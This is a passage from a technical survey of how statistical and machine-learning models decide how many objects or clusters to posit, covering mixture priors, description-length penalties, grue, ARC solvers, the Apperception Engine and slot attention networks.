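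The test on real data used 3,005 mouse brain cells of seven known types, described by their ten most variable genes. When components could tilt, the most probable number of clusters was eight under both priors. Without tilt, it was 16 for the finite mixture and 18 for the Dirichlet process, so the component shape mattered much more than the choice of prior. The model without tilt mostly subdivided the groups that the model with tilt had found, so its output is still fairly easy to interpret. Although eight is close to the true number of types, the eight clusters matched those types poorly, scoring at most 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

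### Emptying and merging surplus components

Another approach is to allow more components than expected and let the surplus ones disappear. Rousseau and Mengersen proved in 2011 when this works, and Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) review their result in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*. The Dirichlet distribution on the weights has a parameter a, and small values of a make very unequal weights more likely. If each component has d parameters of its own and a is less than d/2, the weights of surplus components shrink to zero. If a is greater than d/2, surplus components become copies of real ones and share their weight.

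The threshold comes from comparing the prior probabilities of two ways a surplus component can avoid spoiling the fit. Its weight can be below about 1/√n, which has a prior probability that falls roughly as n^(−a/2). Or it can copy a real component to within about n^(−1/4) in each of d parameters, which has a prior probability of roughly n^(−d/4). The low weight is more probable than the copy when a < d/2.

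Alamichel and colleagues allowed ten components for data from three normal clusters in the plane. Each component has two parameters for its centre and three for its shape, so the threshold is 2.5. The table gives the average number of clusters in the posterior.

| Dirichlet parameter a | 20 points | 200 points | 2,000 points | 20,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 3.04 | 3.07 | 3.01 |
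| 1 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| 2.5 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 9.98 | about 10 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 9.99 | about 10 |

With a = 1, well below the threshold, the model still had 8.7 occupied clusters at 20,000 points. The theorem is about the components' weights, and a component with a very small weight can still be assigned a few of the 20,000 points. Only the extreme setting, a = 0.01, gave a stable count of three.

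Guha, Ho and Nguyen found a correction that recovers the number of components. Their algorithm takes a fitted mixture, merges components that nearly coincide, removes those with very small weights and merges what is left into the neighbours. If the component shape is right and the cut-offs shrink at the correct rate, the count converges to the true number. Alamichel and colleagues extended the proof to several other priors. The user must still choose a constant for the cut-offs, which the theory does not specify. Too small a constant leaves surplus clusters, and too large a constant removes every cluster. Alamichel and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and looking for a stretch where the count stays the same.

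Putting a prior on α can also help. If many points fall into few clusters, small values of α become more probable, which makes new clusters less probable. Ascolani and colleagues proved in 2022 that this makes the Dirichlet process mixture consistent under certain conditions. However, Chaumeny and colleagues used such a prior in their simulations and still saw extra clusters at 10,000 points. They note that the proof may not cover normal components of unknown shape, which researchers use most.

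### Treating a large sample as a small one

All of these corrections assume the right component shape. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from the opposite assumption, that the model is only roughly right. Ordinary Bayesian inference asks how probable the model makes exactly these data. Their coarsened posterior asks how probable it makes data that are close to these, with an uncertain tolerance. For one natural measure of closeness, this comes to roughly the same thing as raising the probability of the data to the power

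1 / (1 + n/m)

where n is the number of points and the user chooses m. If m = 100 and n = 10,000, the power is 1/101 and the sample counts for about 99 points. However large the sample grows, it never counts for more than m. In the Laplace example, a single normal component would then waste about 10 bits in total, roughly what another component costs, so there is little or nothing to gain by splitting.

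Miller and Dunson tested the method on data from two lopsided bell curves. With up to 10,000 points, the ordinary posterior kept adding normal components, while the coarsened one stayed at two. They had set m to 100 because a plot of 100 points shows the two groups but not that their shapes differ from normal. They also analysed the velocities of 4,215 galaxies in the Shapley supercluster. With m between 100 and 500, the components matched the three or four large groups visible in the histogram, whereas the ordinary posterior split these into many small pieces. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) uses the method to sort blood and other cells, because the samples are huge and the groups rarely have the assumed shape.

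The parameter m therefore determines how finely the model divides the data, and Miller and Dunson had no way to learn it from the data. If the model is better than expected, the coarsened posterior is needlessly uncertain. It can also miss real small groups. In Chaumeny and colleagues' simulations, the cluster with 1 percent of the points had about 100 members, but with m = 100 it would carry only about as much weight as one data point.

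Coarsening also applies a single tolerance to all the data, which is awkward if one component has nearly the right shape and another does not. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measure the misfit of each component separately. They ignore any misfit below a tolerance ρ, add up the rest and choose the smallest number of components that minimises the total. They prove that this recovers the true number of components in a mixture if ρ matches the actual misfit and every model with fewer components fits clearly worse. The user still has to decide how much misfit to allow in a component before splitting it in two.

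### Too few data to tell two things apart

With a small sample, the model usually errs the other way, by merging separate things. Suppose half the data come from each of two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and centres a distance δ apart. If δ is 2 or less, the combined density has only one peak. When δ is small, the main evidence for two groups is that the variance is 1 + δ²/4 rather than 1. Adding a second component then shortens the description of the data by about δ⁴/44 bits per point, which is proportional to the square of the excess variance. Describing the extra centre and weight takes about log₂ n bits for n points.

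This gives the sample size at which the average improvement in fit from the second component offsets its simplicity penalty. The last column is for a learner that has to estimate a single standard deviation for both groups.

| Distance between centres (standard deviations) | Points needed, spread known | Points needed, spread unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 670 |
| 1 | 450 | 75,000 |
| 0.5 | 9,800 | 16 million |

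If the spread is known, halving the distance multiplies the required sample by more than 20. If the spread is unknown, one wide component can account for the extra variance, and the only remaining evidence of a second component is that the combined curve is slightly too flat on top to be a single one. The saving then shrinks with the eighth power of the distance, so halving the distance multiplies the required sample by more than 100.

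Wallace and Boulton's two seal species differed by 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting two species that close together from a single measurement with known spread would take about 92,000 skulls. Using thirty measurements together makes the task easier, but Wallace and Boulton had only 63 skulls of the two species.

A model can find too few groups in one dataset and too many in another of the same size. With 10,000 points, a mixture of normal components with unknown spread would still merge two true normal groups one standard deviation apart. Cai and colleagues found that such a model split a single Laplace group into several with the same number of points.

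## How much of the answer is built into the description language?

Adding slope to a language of flat rectangles changed the learner's description from three strips to one shaded square. Learners with different languages might still posit the same objects if each language could express any pattern, as a general programming language can. A theorem about such languages partly supports this idea, but it allows the length of a description to differ between languages by much more than the number of bits needed to describe an object.

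### The price of translation

A description language is universal if it can express any computation, as Python and Lisp can. Write K_U(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program in language U that prints the data x. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits the theorem to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, who found it independently between 1964 and 1966. To prove it, suppose someone writes a Python interpreter in Lisp. Putting this interpreter in front of any Python program turns it into a Lisp program, so the shortest Lisp description of x is longer than the shortest Python description by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the languages swapped. The constant c is the length of the longer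 interpreter, which depends on the two languages but not on x.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that the constant is irrelevant for long enough data, but a single scene may not be long enough. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, and a rectangle in the 64-by-64 image took only 28 bits. Changing the language can therefore change the description length by more than adding ten rectangles would.

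Suppose that in language U, a description with one object is d bits shorter than a description with two. Translation into V can lengthen the first and shorten the second by up to c bits each, so the theorem guarantees that the one-object description is also shorter in V only if d is more than 2c. If c is 300 bits, d has to be more than 600. That is far more than the 10-bit advantage of MacKay's single box over two boxes, or the 67-bit advantage of the sloped square over the three flat strips.

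More data help only if the difference grows quickly enough. When one normal component had to fit Laplace data, the misfit added 0.10 bits per point, so it would exceed 600 bits after about 6,000 points. But if the data come from one normal distribution, the advantage of one component over two grows only as (3/2) log₂ n, and would reach 600 bits at 2⁴⁰⁰ points, a 121-digit number. So data can make a learner add an object that has a long description in its language, but may never make it drop a superfluous one whose description is short.

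The constant can also be as large as we like. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make any chosen string simple. If we change an ordinary universal language so that a certain very short program runs a certain long program, the language is still universal, but whatever the long program prints now has a very short description. We could make the film in which the ball stops behind the box and a second ball rolls out simple in this way. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" for short sequences, for the same reason.

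### Grue

To exclude such languages as contrived, we would have to say what makes a language contrived, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how hard that is. He defined a thing as grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. If the date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after the date.

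Green seems simpler than grue in English, where the definition of grue mentions two colours and a date. Suppose other people grew up with the words grue and bleen, where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. They would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". If the date is one of 1,024 days, stating it takes 10 bits. Those bits are part of the grue hypothesis in English but part of the green hypothesis in the other language, whatever anyone observes before the date.

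Objects can also be like grue. Take two balls, A and B, and define one object as A up to frame 500 and B afterwards, and another as B up to frame 500 and A afterwards. Together these objects cover exactly the same pixels as the balls. In an ordinary language, describing each of them requires a switch at frame 500, but in a language built around them, describing the ordinary balls requires the switch.

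Goodman's solution was to prefer what he called entrenched predicates, which people have often used in past predictions. The choice then depends on a language's history as well as its form. A learner that shortens its most useful expressions does something similar.

### Squares on layers

If a learning system has an explicit description language, we can see how much of its result comes from that language. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (Ferré, 2023) presents such a system for a set of puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle has about three example pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid and apply it to a new input.

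Ferré's language describes a grid as a coloured background with a stack of layers, or as a repeating tile. Each layer contains one object, a point or a rectangle in a single colour. A mask specifies which cells of the rectangle the object fills, such as all of them, only the border or a checkerboard pattern. Because each object has only one colour, a flag with two differently coloured stripes is at least two objects, whatever the data.

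To parse a grid, the program divides it into single-coloured parts and then tries unions of these parts as objects, working from the top layer down. Most grids have several possible parses. The program generates up to 64 and uses the three shortest to improve its model.

Choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a colour out of ten takes about 3.3. Ferré adds bits for leaving a property open, which favours specific models, and uses fewer for copying a value from the input grid, which favours outputs that depend on inputs. If the description gets a cell wrong, the program corrects it with a one-cell object, which takes the usual number of bits. Ferré also counts each example ten times, because three examples would otherwise justify only very simple models.

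One of the puzzles shows a small square inside a larger one on a black background. In the first example, a yellow square of 2 by 2 cells is inside a red square of 4 by 4. The output removes the background and swaps the two colours. The program starts with an empty model and at each step makes the change that shortens the total description most, with inputs and outputs weighted equally. It adds the large square to the input model, then adds a square to the output model, and then makes the output grid the same size as the large square. It then adds the small square to the input model. Three more steps derive the colours and position in the output from the input.

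The finished model takes 169 bits, 71 for the input and 97 for the output. Each input grid takes another 79 bits on average to specify its sizes, colours and positions. The output grids take no further bits, since the model computes them exactly.

Layers in the description language let this model contain a full red square with a yellow square covering its middle. Without layers, the same cells would be a red ring around a yellow square, and the output rule would have to refer to the ring.

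The program solved 96 of 400 training puzzles and 23 of 400 harder evaluation puzzles. Doubling the one-minute time limit did not help it solve more, and neither did keeping three candidate models at each step instead of one. This suggests that the description language limited the result more than the search did.

Ferré also compared the models with instructions that people had written for the same puzzles. He gives no count of matches, but reports that the program and the people identified the same objects in most cases. The simplicity penalty sometimes made up for something the description language could not express. For instance, the language cannot refer to the most common colour in an input grid, but the shortest description tends to pick out the largest object, which often has that colour.

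This agreement comes partly from the language. A puzzle has a correct model to compare only if the language could express its solution. Chollet designed the puzzles around ideas such as objects, and Ferré chose the program's settings using the training puzzles. When Ferré later applied the same search to spreadsheet tasks, with a language for text, the units it found were runs of letters or digits instead of rectangles.

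The successor system in *MADIL* (2025) adds collections and patterns that depend on one another to the language. It also replaces the step-by-step search with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of changes. Collections should help with one of the earlier failures, in which every training example had one object but the test grid had several.

### A cell that nobody observed

Ferré's program finds objects in cells that it can see. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, built a system that can also posit objects that never appear in the data. They call it the Apperception Engine. Its input is a series of simple facts, such as "sensor a is on at step 3", and its output is a theory with four parts:

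- a type signature, which lists the objects and their types, properties and relations
- the initial facts
- rules, some for what holds within a time step and some for what happens at the next one
- constraints, which specify for instance that a sensor is either on or off and never both.

A fact stays true until an incompatible fact replaces it. Rules can't name individual objects, so a theory can't have a special law for one ball.

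The penalty on a theory is the number of initial facts plus the number of atoms in its rules, where an atom is a single statement such as "X is on". It doesn't include the signature or the constraints. Adding an object therefore doesn't increase the penalty by itself, but adding facts about it does.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two sensors, a and b, that both repeat the pattern on, on, off, with b one step behind a. In one theory, each sensor goes through three hidden states and is off in the third. This takes 4 initial facts and 12 atoms in rules, for a total penalty of 16. Another theory adds a third cell, c, which no sensor observes. The three cells form a ring, and at each step every cell takes its left neighbour's previous state. The hidden cell makes the rules simpler, so this theory needs 6 initial facts but only 6 atoms in rules, for a total penalty of 12.

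This preference depends on small choices in the language. In another run, the signature started with a grid object, and the final theories had to place every sensor on the grid. The engine first found a more compact version of the theory with hidden states, and later a version of the ring. Counting the atoms gives 15 for both. The hidden cell's advantage disappeared because that cell also had to be placed on the grid.

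The order of the search also favours small theories. The engine tries one signature after another, adding variables, properties, objects and longer rules, and searches for the simplest theory that each signature allows. When time runs out, it returns the simplest theory found so far. It may never reach a signature with many hidden objects, even if such a signature allows a simpler theory.

In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) contrast such hidden objects with the latent variables that neural networks compute from their input. They argue that those variables only summarise the input, while the engine constructed cell c to make sense of its input.

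### Simplicity and unity

Besides explaining the data at low cost, a theory has to meet four unity conditions:

- **Spatial unity:** a chain of relations connects every pair of objects at every time step.
- **Conceptual unity:** every property and relation appears in some constraint.
- **Static unity:** every state satisfies all the constraints and the rules for a single time step.
- **Temporal unity:** causal rules link each state to the next.

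Their effect is clearest when one object hides another. Evans and colleagues generated 20 tasks in which each object moves along its own row of a grid. An eye below each column sees only the nearest object in that column. Suppose the grid has five columns, and A moves right along the bottom row while B moves left along the row above. They start at opposite ends and move one column per step. At the third step both are in column 3 and A hides B, so the data show B in columns 5, 4, 2 and 1 but omit its position at the third step. A rule that moves every left-moving object one column left per step places B in column 3 at that step. The engine got every hidden position right in 90 percent of the tasks.

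The data in these tasks already list A and B as separate objects, and Evans and colleagues prove that any object in the data appears in every state of any theory that meets the unity conditions. The engine therefore did not have to infer that B continues to exist. For B, conceptual unity requires a constraint on positions, such as that each object is in exactly one column, and static unity applies that constraint at every step, so B must be somewhere even while A hides it. This form of object permanence comes from the language and the unity conditions, and would hold without any simplicity penalty.

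However, unity doesn't guarantee a useful theory. Evans and colleagues prove that every series of readings has a theory that meets all four conditions but only memorises the data, with a new hidden state for each object at each time step. For a sensor that alternates between on and off for seven steps, the simplicity penalty rules out this theory, which has a penalty of 28, because a theory with two rules, "on becomes off" and "off becomes on", has a penalty of 5. The memorised theory also predicts the next reading wrongly, because it has no rule for leaving the seventh state.

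The experimenters then removed one requirement at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the engine predicted every reading at the final step.

| Tasks | Complete engine | Without conceptual unity | Without spatial unity | Without cost minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata (256) | 97.3 | 5.3 | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| Rhythms and tunes (30) | 73.3 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 56.6 |
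| Letter sequences (30) | 76.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

The comparison between removing conceptual unity and removing cost minimisation isn't quite fair to either, though it seems to show that conceptual unity accounts for nearly all of the engine's success and simplicity matters only for music. Removing conceptual unity leaves the language unable to describe change, because without constraints no two facts are incompatible, so nothing that becomes true ever stops being true. Removing cost minimisation still leaves some simplicity in place, because the engine returns the first theory it finds and it tries small signatures early.

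The strict engine also adds hidden states to explain errors. Given 20 readings that were identical except for one wrong value, it added three hidden states that count up to the error. Evans and colleagues built a version that can leave readings unexplained but incurs a penalty for doing so. This version still predicted well when up to 30 percent of the readings were wrong, but it needed about 30 steps of clean data to find patterns that the strict version found in 10.

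### Learning a vocabulary of changes

People designed both of these languages. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called NEO that learns its own vocabulary, though for changes rather than objects. Each training example is a pair of observations, one before a change and one after. NEO explains the change as a series of steps. Each step uses one code from a learned list, and the codes have no preset meanings.

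The number of steps raises the same problem as the number of objects. If something moves right and then down, this could be two steps or a single diagonal one. Baek and colleagues choose the number of steps k that gives the smallest value of

λᵏ × (reconstruction error after k steps)

where λ is greater than 1. With λ = 1.2, another step is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than a sixth. They introduced this rule because a fixed number of steps would split simple events into too many pieces, and such small pieces would be hard to reuse.

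In the simplest test, an object moves across a grid of 10 by 10 cells. There are 24 different moves of one to three cells, ignoring the order of the steps. In the hardest version, the training data contained only 11 of them, and "up" was the only single-cell move, so NEO had to learn the other three directions from longer moves. NEO then had to infer a program from one example of a new move and apply it from a different starting point. It succeeded in 93 percent of cases, and in 85 percent when the moves took four to eight steps. A network that used a single code for each whole change scored 98 percent on familiar moves and zero on new ones.

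The penalty on steps doesn't explain this success. In the grid tests, Baek and colleagues set λ, which sets this penalty, to 0.95 and 1.00. A value of 1.00 applies no penalty, and 0.95 slightly favours longer programs. In tests with arithmetic and image editing, λ ended within about 1 percent of 1.

With a strong penalty (λ = 1.2) and 36 codes available, success on new combinations fell to 16 percent, and many codes now stood for whole moves, such as right and then down. The rule adds a penalty for each step but none for each code, and 36 codes are enough to give each of the 24 moves its own. In the terms of the debate about parsimony, the rule penalises individuals but not kinds, so NEO merged steps and used more kinds of step.

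Baek and colleagues also require every intermediate state to correspond to a possible observation, so a program can't pass through meaningless states on its way to the right answer. Without this requirement, success fell to zero in every test. As in the Apperception Engine, a condition on the form of the theory mattered more than the penalty on its length.

### Paying for new words

These results support the view that the description language largely determines which objects a model contains. But a learner can also treat its language as part of the model, and add a new word only if the word shortens the whole description. Suppose a language of flat rectangles can define slope in 150 bits, and describing a shaded square takes about 67 fewer bits with slope than without it. Adding the word would then shorten the whole description if there were at least three such squares. After adding it, the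 learner would describe every shaded square as one object.

DreamCoder, a program learner that Ferré discusses, alternates between solving tasks and searching its solutions for common pieces, which it adds to a library if they make the programs shorter. This resembles Goodman's entrenchment, since an expression gets a shorter description because it has been useful before.

Amornbunchornvej, whose rule for adding a dimension appeared earlier, also derives which dimension to add. With squared error, the best choice is the direction along which the squared remaining errors have the largest sum. If the predictions for two observations are off by 4 and 2 in the same direction, a dimension along it removes 16 + 4 = 20 units of squared error. A dimension at right angles to all the errors removes none, so the learner never adds it. In this model, the data determine the new concept as well as whether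 to accept it.

Learning across many scenes reduces the effect of the choice of language, because the constant c in the invariance theorem applies once to all the data together. If c is 300 bits, that is 0.3 bits per scene over 1,000 scenes, far less than a 28-bit object. A way of describing scenes that saves one bit per scene in one language will also be shorter in the other after about 600 scenes. Ferré's program, by contrast, starts each puzzle afresh, so it has only a few examples to outweigh its choice of language.

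A learned language still depends on the original one, because new words are defined in an older language, which determines how heavily they are penalized. Amornbunchornvej's learner can add any direction, but the space of possible directions, the measure of error and the penalty are all fixed in advance. In Ferré's comparison of ARC solvers, a system based on DreamCoder solved 22 of the 400 training puzzles, while Ferré's system, which uses a fixed language of objects and layers, solved 96. The two systems differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a good starting language can help more than the ability to extend a poor one.

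The language therefore matters most when a learner has only one scene or a few examples, and less when many scenes share a vocabulary. Even then, the learner can use the data to correct only the choices that affect how long the description of the data is. If the date in grue's definition is still in the future, a learner that starts with grue instead of green has no reason to switch, however many emeralds it has seen.

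## How do slot networks divide an image, and why do they split and merge objects?

Ferré's program and the Apperception Engine describe data in a language that people designed. In a slot network, people choose only the format, a set of interchangeable vectors, and training on images determines what each vector holds. Whether a slot holds one whole object, part of one or several depends largely on what the training objective penalises. The earliest of the main designs penalised the number of objects, later ones penalised the information in each slot, and most since 2020 have penalised neither.

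### A penalty on each object

Eslami, Heess and colleagues (2016), in *Attend, Infer, Repeat*, built a network, AIR, that explains an image one object at a time. At each step it outputs a presence variable, which is 1 or 0. If the value is 1, the network also outputs three numbers for the object's position and scale and a code for its appearance, and a decoder draws the object. At the first 0 it stops. The underlying model of an image x is

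p(x) = Σₙ p(n) ∫ p(x | z) p(z | n) dz

where n is the number of objects and z contains their descriptions. Like the finite mixtures with a prior on K, this model has a prior on the number of things. Training maximises a lower bound on the log evidence, so each object has to improve the fit by more than it adds in penalties. One penalty comes from p(n), for which Eslami and colleagues used a geometric distribution. If each further object were half as probable as the one before, this would add one bit per object. The other penalty is for the information in the object's position and appearance.

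The training set had 60,000 unlabeled images of 50 by 50 pixels, each with zero, one or two handwritten digits. AIR could take up to three steps per image. It learned to count the digits correctly and never used the third step. Eslami and colleagues attribute this to training that pushed AIR to explain the scene but penalized each object it used. When they trained it on handwritten characters from many alphabets, the units it found resembled pen strokes instead of whole characters. A plausible reason is that the same strokes occur in many characters, so a decoder that learns to draw strokes can reuse them.

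### A penalty on what each slot stores

AIR places a box around each object, which suits digits better than irregular shapes that overlap. Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *MONet*, used masks instead. An attention network produces one mask at a time, and each mask takes a share of whatever the earlier masks have left at each pixel. If the first takes 0.9 of a pixel, the rest have 0.1 to divide between them. This is stick-breaking again, carried out separately at every pixel, except that the last mask takes all that remains. A single variational autoencoder then encodes and redraws each masked region in turn. Training minimises

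−log Σₖ mₖ p(x | zₖ) + β × KL(slots) + γ × KL(masks)

where mₖ is the mask of slot k and zₖ is its content. The last term penalises masks that the autoencoder can't redraw from the slots.

MONet's loss has no term for the number of slots, but each slot in use adds to the KL penalty. If MONet split a red ball between two slots, both would have to store the colour red and a position, so splitting the ball would increase the penalty.

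To test whether this loss favours the right division, Burgess and colleagues supplied the masks themselves for images of a room with one to three objects in view. With correct masks, the autoencoder reconstructed the room much better than with a single mask covering everything, at a similar KL penalty. With masks taken from a different image, both the reconstruction error and the KL penalty were higher than in either other case. The correct division therefore had the lowest loss of the three. They explain that a network of limited size works more efficiently if it can reuse the same processing for every object. Because they varied the masks and not β, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

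When MONet learned its own masks, it gave the floor and each object a separate slot but merged the walls and sky into one. It was trained on rooms with at most three objects, but with two extra slots it also segmented rooms with six.

IODINE, from *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (2019), has the same kind of decoder but starts from a rough guess about all the slots and refines it repeatedly. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) explains that IODINE also trains on a lower bound on the evidence, so it has a KL penalty. Its designers found that colour was a strong cue for where it drew boundaries, especially in the early rounds of refinement.

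### Slot Attention step by step

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) replaced these procedures with a much faster one. On the same eight processors, its network trained in about a day, while IODINE needed about a week. Most later slot networks use this method.

An encoder first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each of which includes its position. The method then draws K slots from a single normal distribution with a learned mean and spread. Since they all come from the same distribution, any slot can hold any object.

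Next, the method computes a score M for how well each feature matches each slot, and converts the scores into weights with a softmax across the slots:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

Here i is a feature and j is a slot. With two slots, a feature that scores 2 with one and 0 with the other gets weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Each feature's weights add up to one across the slots, so every feature is divided among them, and a larger weight for one slot means smaller weights for the others. In ordinary attention, the weights add up to one across the inputs instead, so every slot could give almost no weight to the same part of the image.

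Each slot then takes a weighted average of the features. Suppose a slot has weight 0.88 on each of ten features from a ball and 0.12 on each of 30 features from the background. The ball contributes 8.8 of a total weight of 12.4, or 71 percent, although it accounts for only a quarter of the features. A small recurrent network, shared by all slots, combines this average with the slot's previous content. The slot now resembles the ball more closely, so it matches the ball's features better in the next round. Three rounds are usually enough.

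Finally, a decoder produces a complete image from each slot, along with a mask value for every pixel. Another softmax across the slots turns the mask values into weights, and the weighted average of the slots' images is the reconstruction. The loss is only the mean squared difference between the reconstruction and the original image.

The procedure closely resembles k-means clustering, with slots as the cluster centres, and it also needs the number of clusters to be set in advance. On computer-rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, it matched IODINE's score of 98.8 out of 100 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with the true objects. It scored 98.5 on the same scenes in greyscale, so it can find objects without colour in simple scenes.

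### Why a free slot invites splitting

The squared-error loss contains no penalty for using a slot. A network with an extra slot could leave it empty and reconstruct the image as well as before, so adding a slot never raises the lowest achievable error. If the extra slot can reduce the error even slightly, the loss favours using it.

In the shaded-square example, encoding the misfit took 246/k² bits with k flat strips, and a learner with a penalty of 28 bits per rectangle stopped at three strips. Without that penalty, a learner with seven rectangles available would use all seven, because the misfit would fall from 27 bits with three strips to 5 with seven. Similarly, when the components of a statistical mixture had the wrong shape, the posterior typically ended up at whatever upper limit the user had set on their number. A slot also has a fixed length, such as 128 numbers, so giving a complicated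 object two slots doubles the space for its details.

With too few slots, the softmax makes merging unavoidable, because every feature has to go to some slot.

Spare slots don't always split objects. In Locatello and colleagues' scenes of simple solids, slots without an object held only some of the background. One slot can probably draw a plain cube almost perfectly, so a second would reduce the error very little. With a more detailed object, a second slot can reduce the error more. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) found that models trained and tested with too many slots used the extra ones to split true objects into parts. It left open whether people would recognise these parts.

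The splitting seems to arise mainly in training. Changing the number of slots after training did not fix a model trained with the wrong number, and it had little effect on a model trained with a suitable number. *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (2023) reports a similar result for a model trained on YouTube videos with seven slots. The model's performance worsened steadily with fewer slots at test time but stayed fairly good with as many as twelve.

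### Two measures that can disagree

Splitting and merging can look more or less serious depending on the measure. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares pairs of pixels. A pair counts as correct if the model and the true masks both group the two pixels together or both separate them. The index is scaled so that a random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1, or 100 as a percentage. Researchers usually leave out the background and call the result the foreground ARI.

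Mean best overlap (mBO) compares slot masks with the masks of the true objects. For each object, it takes the best-fitting slot mask and divides the area the two masks share by the total area they cover. It then averages the results over all objects.

Suppose a picture contains one large object of 1,000 pixels and five small ones of 50 pixels each. One model merges the five small objects into a single slot. Another keeps them apart but cuts the large object in half.

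| Error | Slots holding objects | Foreground ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small objects merged | 2 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Large object cut in half | 7 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

The merging model scores far better than the splitting model on ARI but far worse on mBO. ARI is computed over pairs of pixels, so the large object dominates it: 1,000 pixels form about 500,000 pairs, whereas 50 pixels form only 1,225. In mBO, all six objects count equally.

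Both measures also ignore some errors. A slot can extend into the background without lowering the foreground ARI. Extra fragments of an object don't lower mBO as long as one slot fits the object well, and mBO can match the same slot to several objects. Some researchers therefore also report the mean intersection over union, a stricter score that matches each object to a different slot.

Fan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Slot Attention*, measured how these scores change with the number of slots. Their test scenes, MOVi-E, contain 12 scanned objects on average and at most 23. Precision in the table is the share of pixel pairs in the same slot that belong to the same object, so merging objects lowers it. Recall is the share of pixel pairs from the same object that the model puts in the same slot, so splitting objects lowers it.

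| Slots | Precision | Recall | Foreground ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.4 | 85.3 | 36.8 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 68.2 | 88.7 | 68.7 | 12.0 |
| 9 | 77.3 | 87.8 | 76.0 | 25.4 |
| 13 | 83.7 | 77.4 | 73.7 | 29.1 |
| 18 | 86.1 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 29.6 |
| 24 | 88.1 | 57.8 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

The ARI is highest with nine slots, fewer than the average number of objects, while mBO is still rising at 24 slots. A researcher could therefore justify either number, depending on which measure they used. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the ARI fell from 41.9 with six slots to 20.8 with 33.

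### Pixels or features

The reconstruction target also affects where the boundaries fall. If the target is pixels, a slot reduces the error most easily by covering a region of one colour. A white shirt may then share a slot with the white wall behind it, while the person's face goes to another. Locatello and colleagues expected their network to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures for this reason, and suggested trying other losses.

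DINOSAUR, the system in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022), instead trains its slots to reconstruct the features that DINO, a large pretrained vision network, computes for each patch of the image. DINO learned from images without labels, and its features depend more on what a patch shows than on the patch's exact colour. Features from a shirt and a face may be more alike than features from a shirt and a wall.

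The change made slot networks usable on photographs. In figures collected in *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026), Slot Attention with a pixel target has an mBO of 24.6 on PASCAL VOC, and DINOSAUR has 44.0. PASCAL VOC photographs mostly show one or a few prominent objects. On COCO, the scores are 17.2 and 32.3.

But two sheep standing side by side also have similar features, so one slot can reconstruct both quite well. The target contains plenty of information about what kind of object a patch belongs to, but less about which individual. How much merging this causes depends on the decoder. Fan and colleagues note that a transformer decoder, which reconstructs the image from all slots jointly, tends to group related things, while a decoder that draws each slot separately is better at keeping individuals apart.

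The scores on PASCAL VOC fit this account. With the transformer decoder, DINOSAUR scores 44.0 if every sheep counts as a separate object and 51.2 if all sheep in a picture count as one. With separate decoding, the scores are 39.5 and 40.9. The transformer version scores higher in both cases, but its lead is much larger when merging objects of the same class is correct.

### Putting a price on slots again

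The most direct repair is to restore a penalty on the number of objects. Fan and colleagues did this with AdaSlot, which starts with more slots than any image should need. A small network decides for each slot whether to keep it, and the decoder ignores the rest. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × expected number of slots kept

so a slot is worth keeping if it reduces the error by more than λ. This is the same break-even rule as for adding a rectangle to an image, with λ in place of the 28 bits.

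Raising λ on MOVi-E moved the model from splitting objects to merging them. At λ = 0.01, precision was 87 and recall 60, about the same as with 24 fixed slots. At 0.1, precision was 85 and recall 79. At 0.5, precision fell to 38, and at 1 the model put the entire image in one slot. In MDL, the description language determines how much each object adds to the description length. Here the error is a squared difference between features, which has no natural common unit with a count of slots, so λ has to be chosen separately. Fan and colleagues used 0.1 for the synthetic scenes and 0.5 for COCO.

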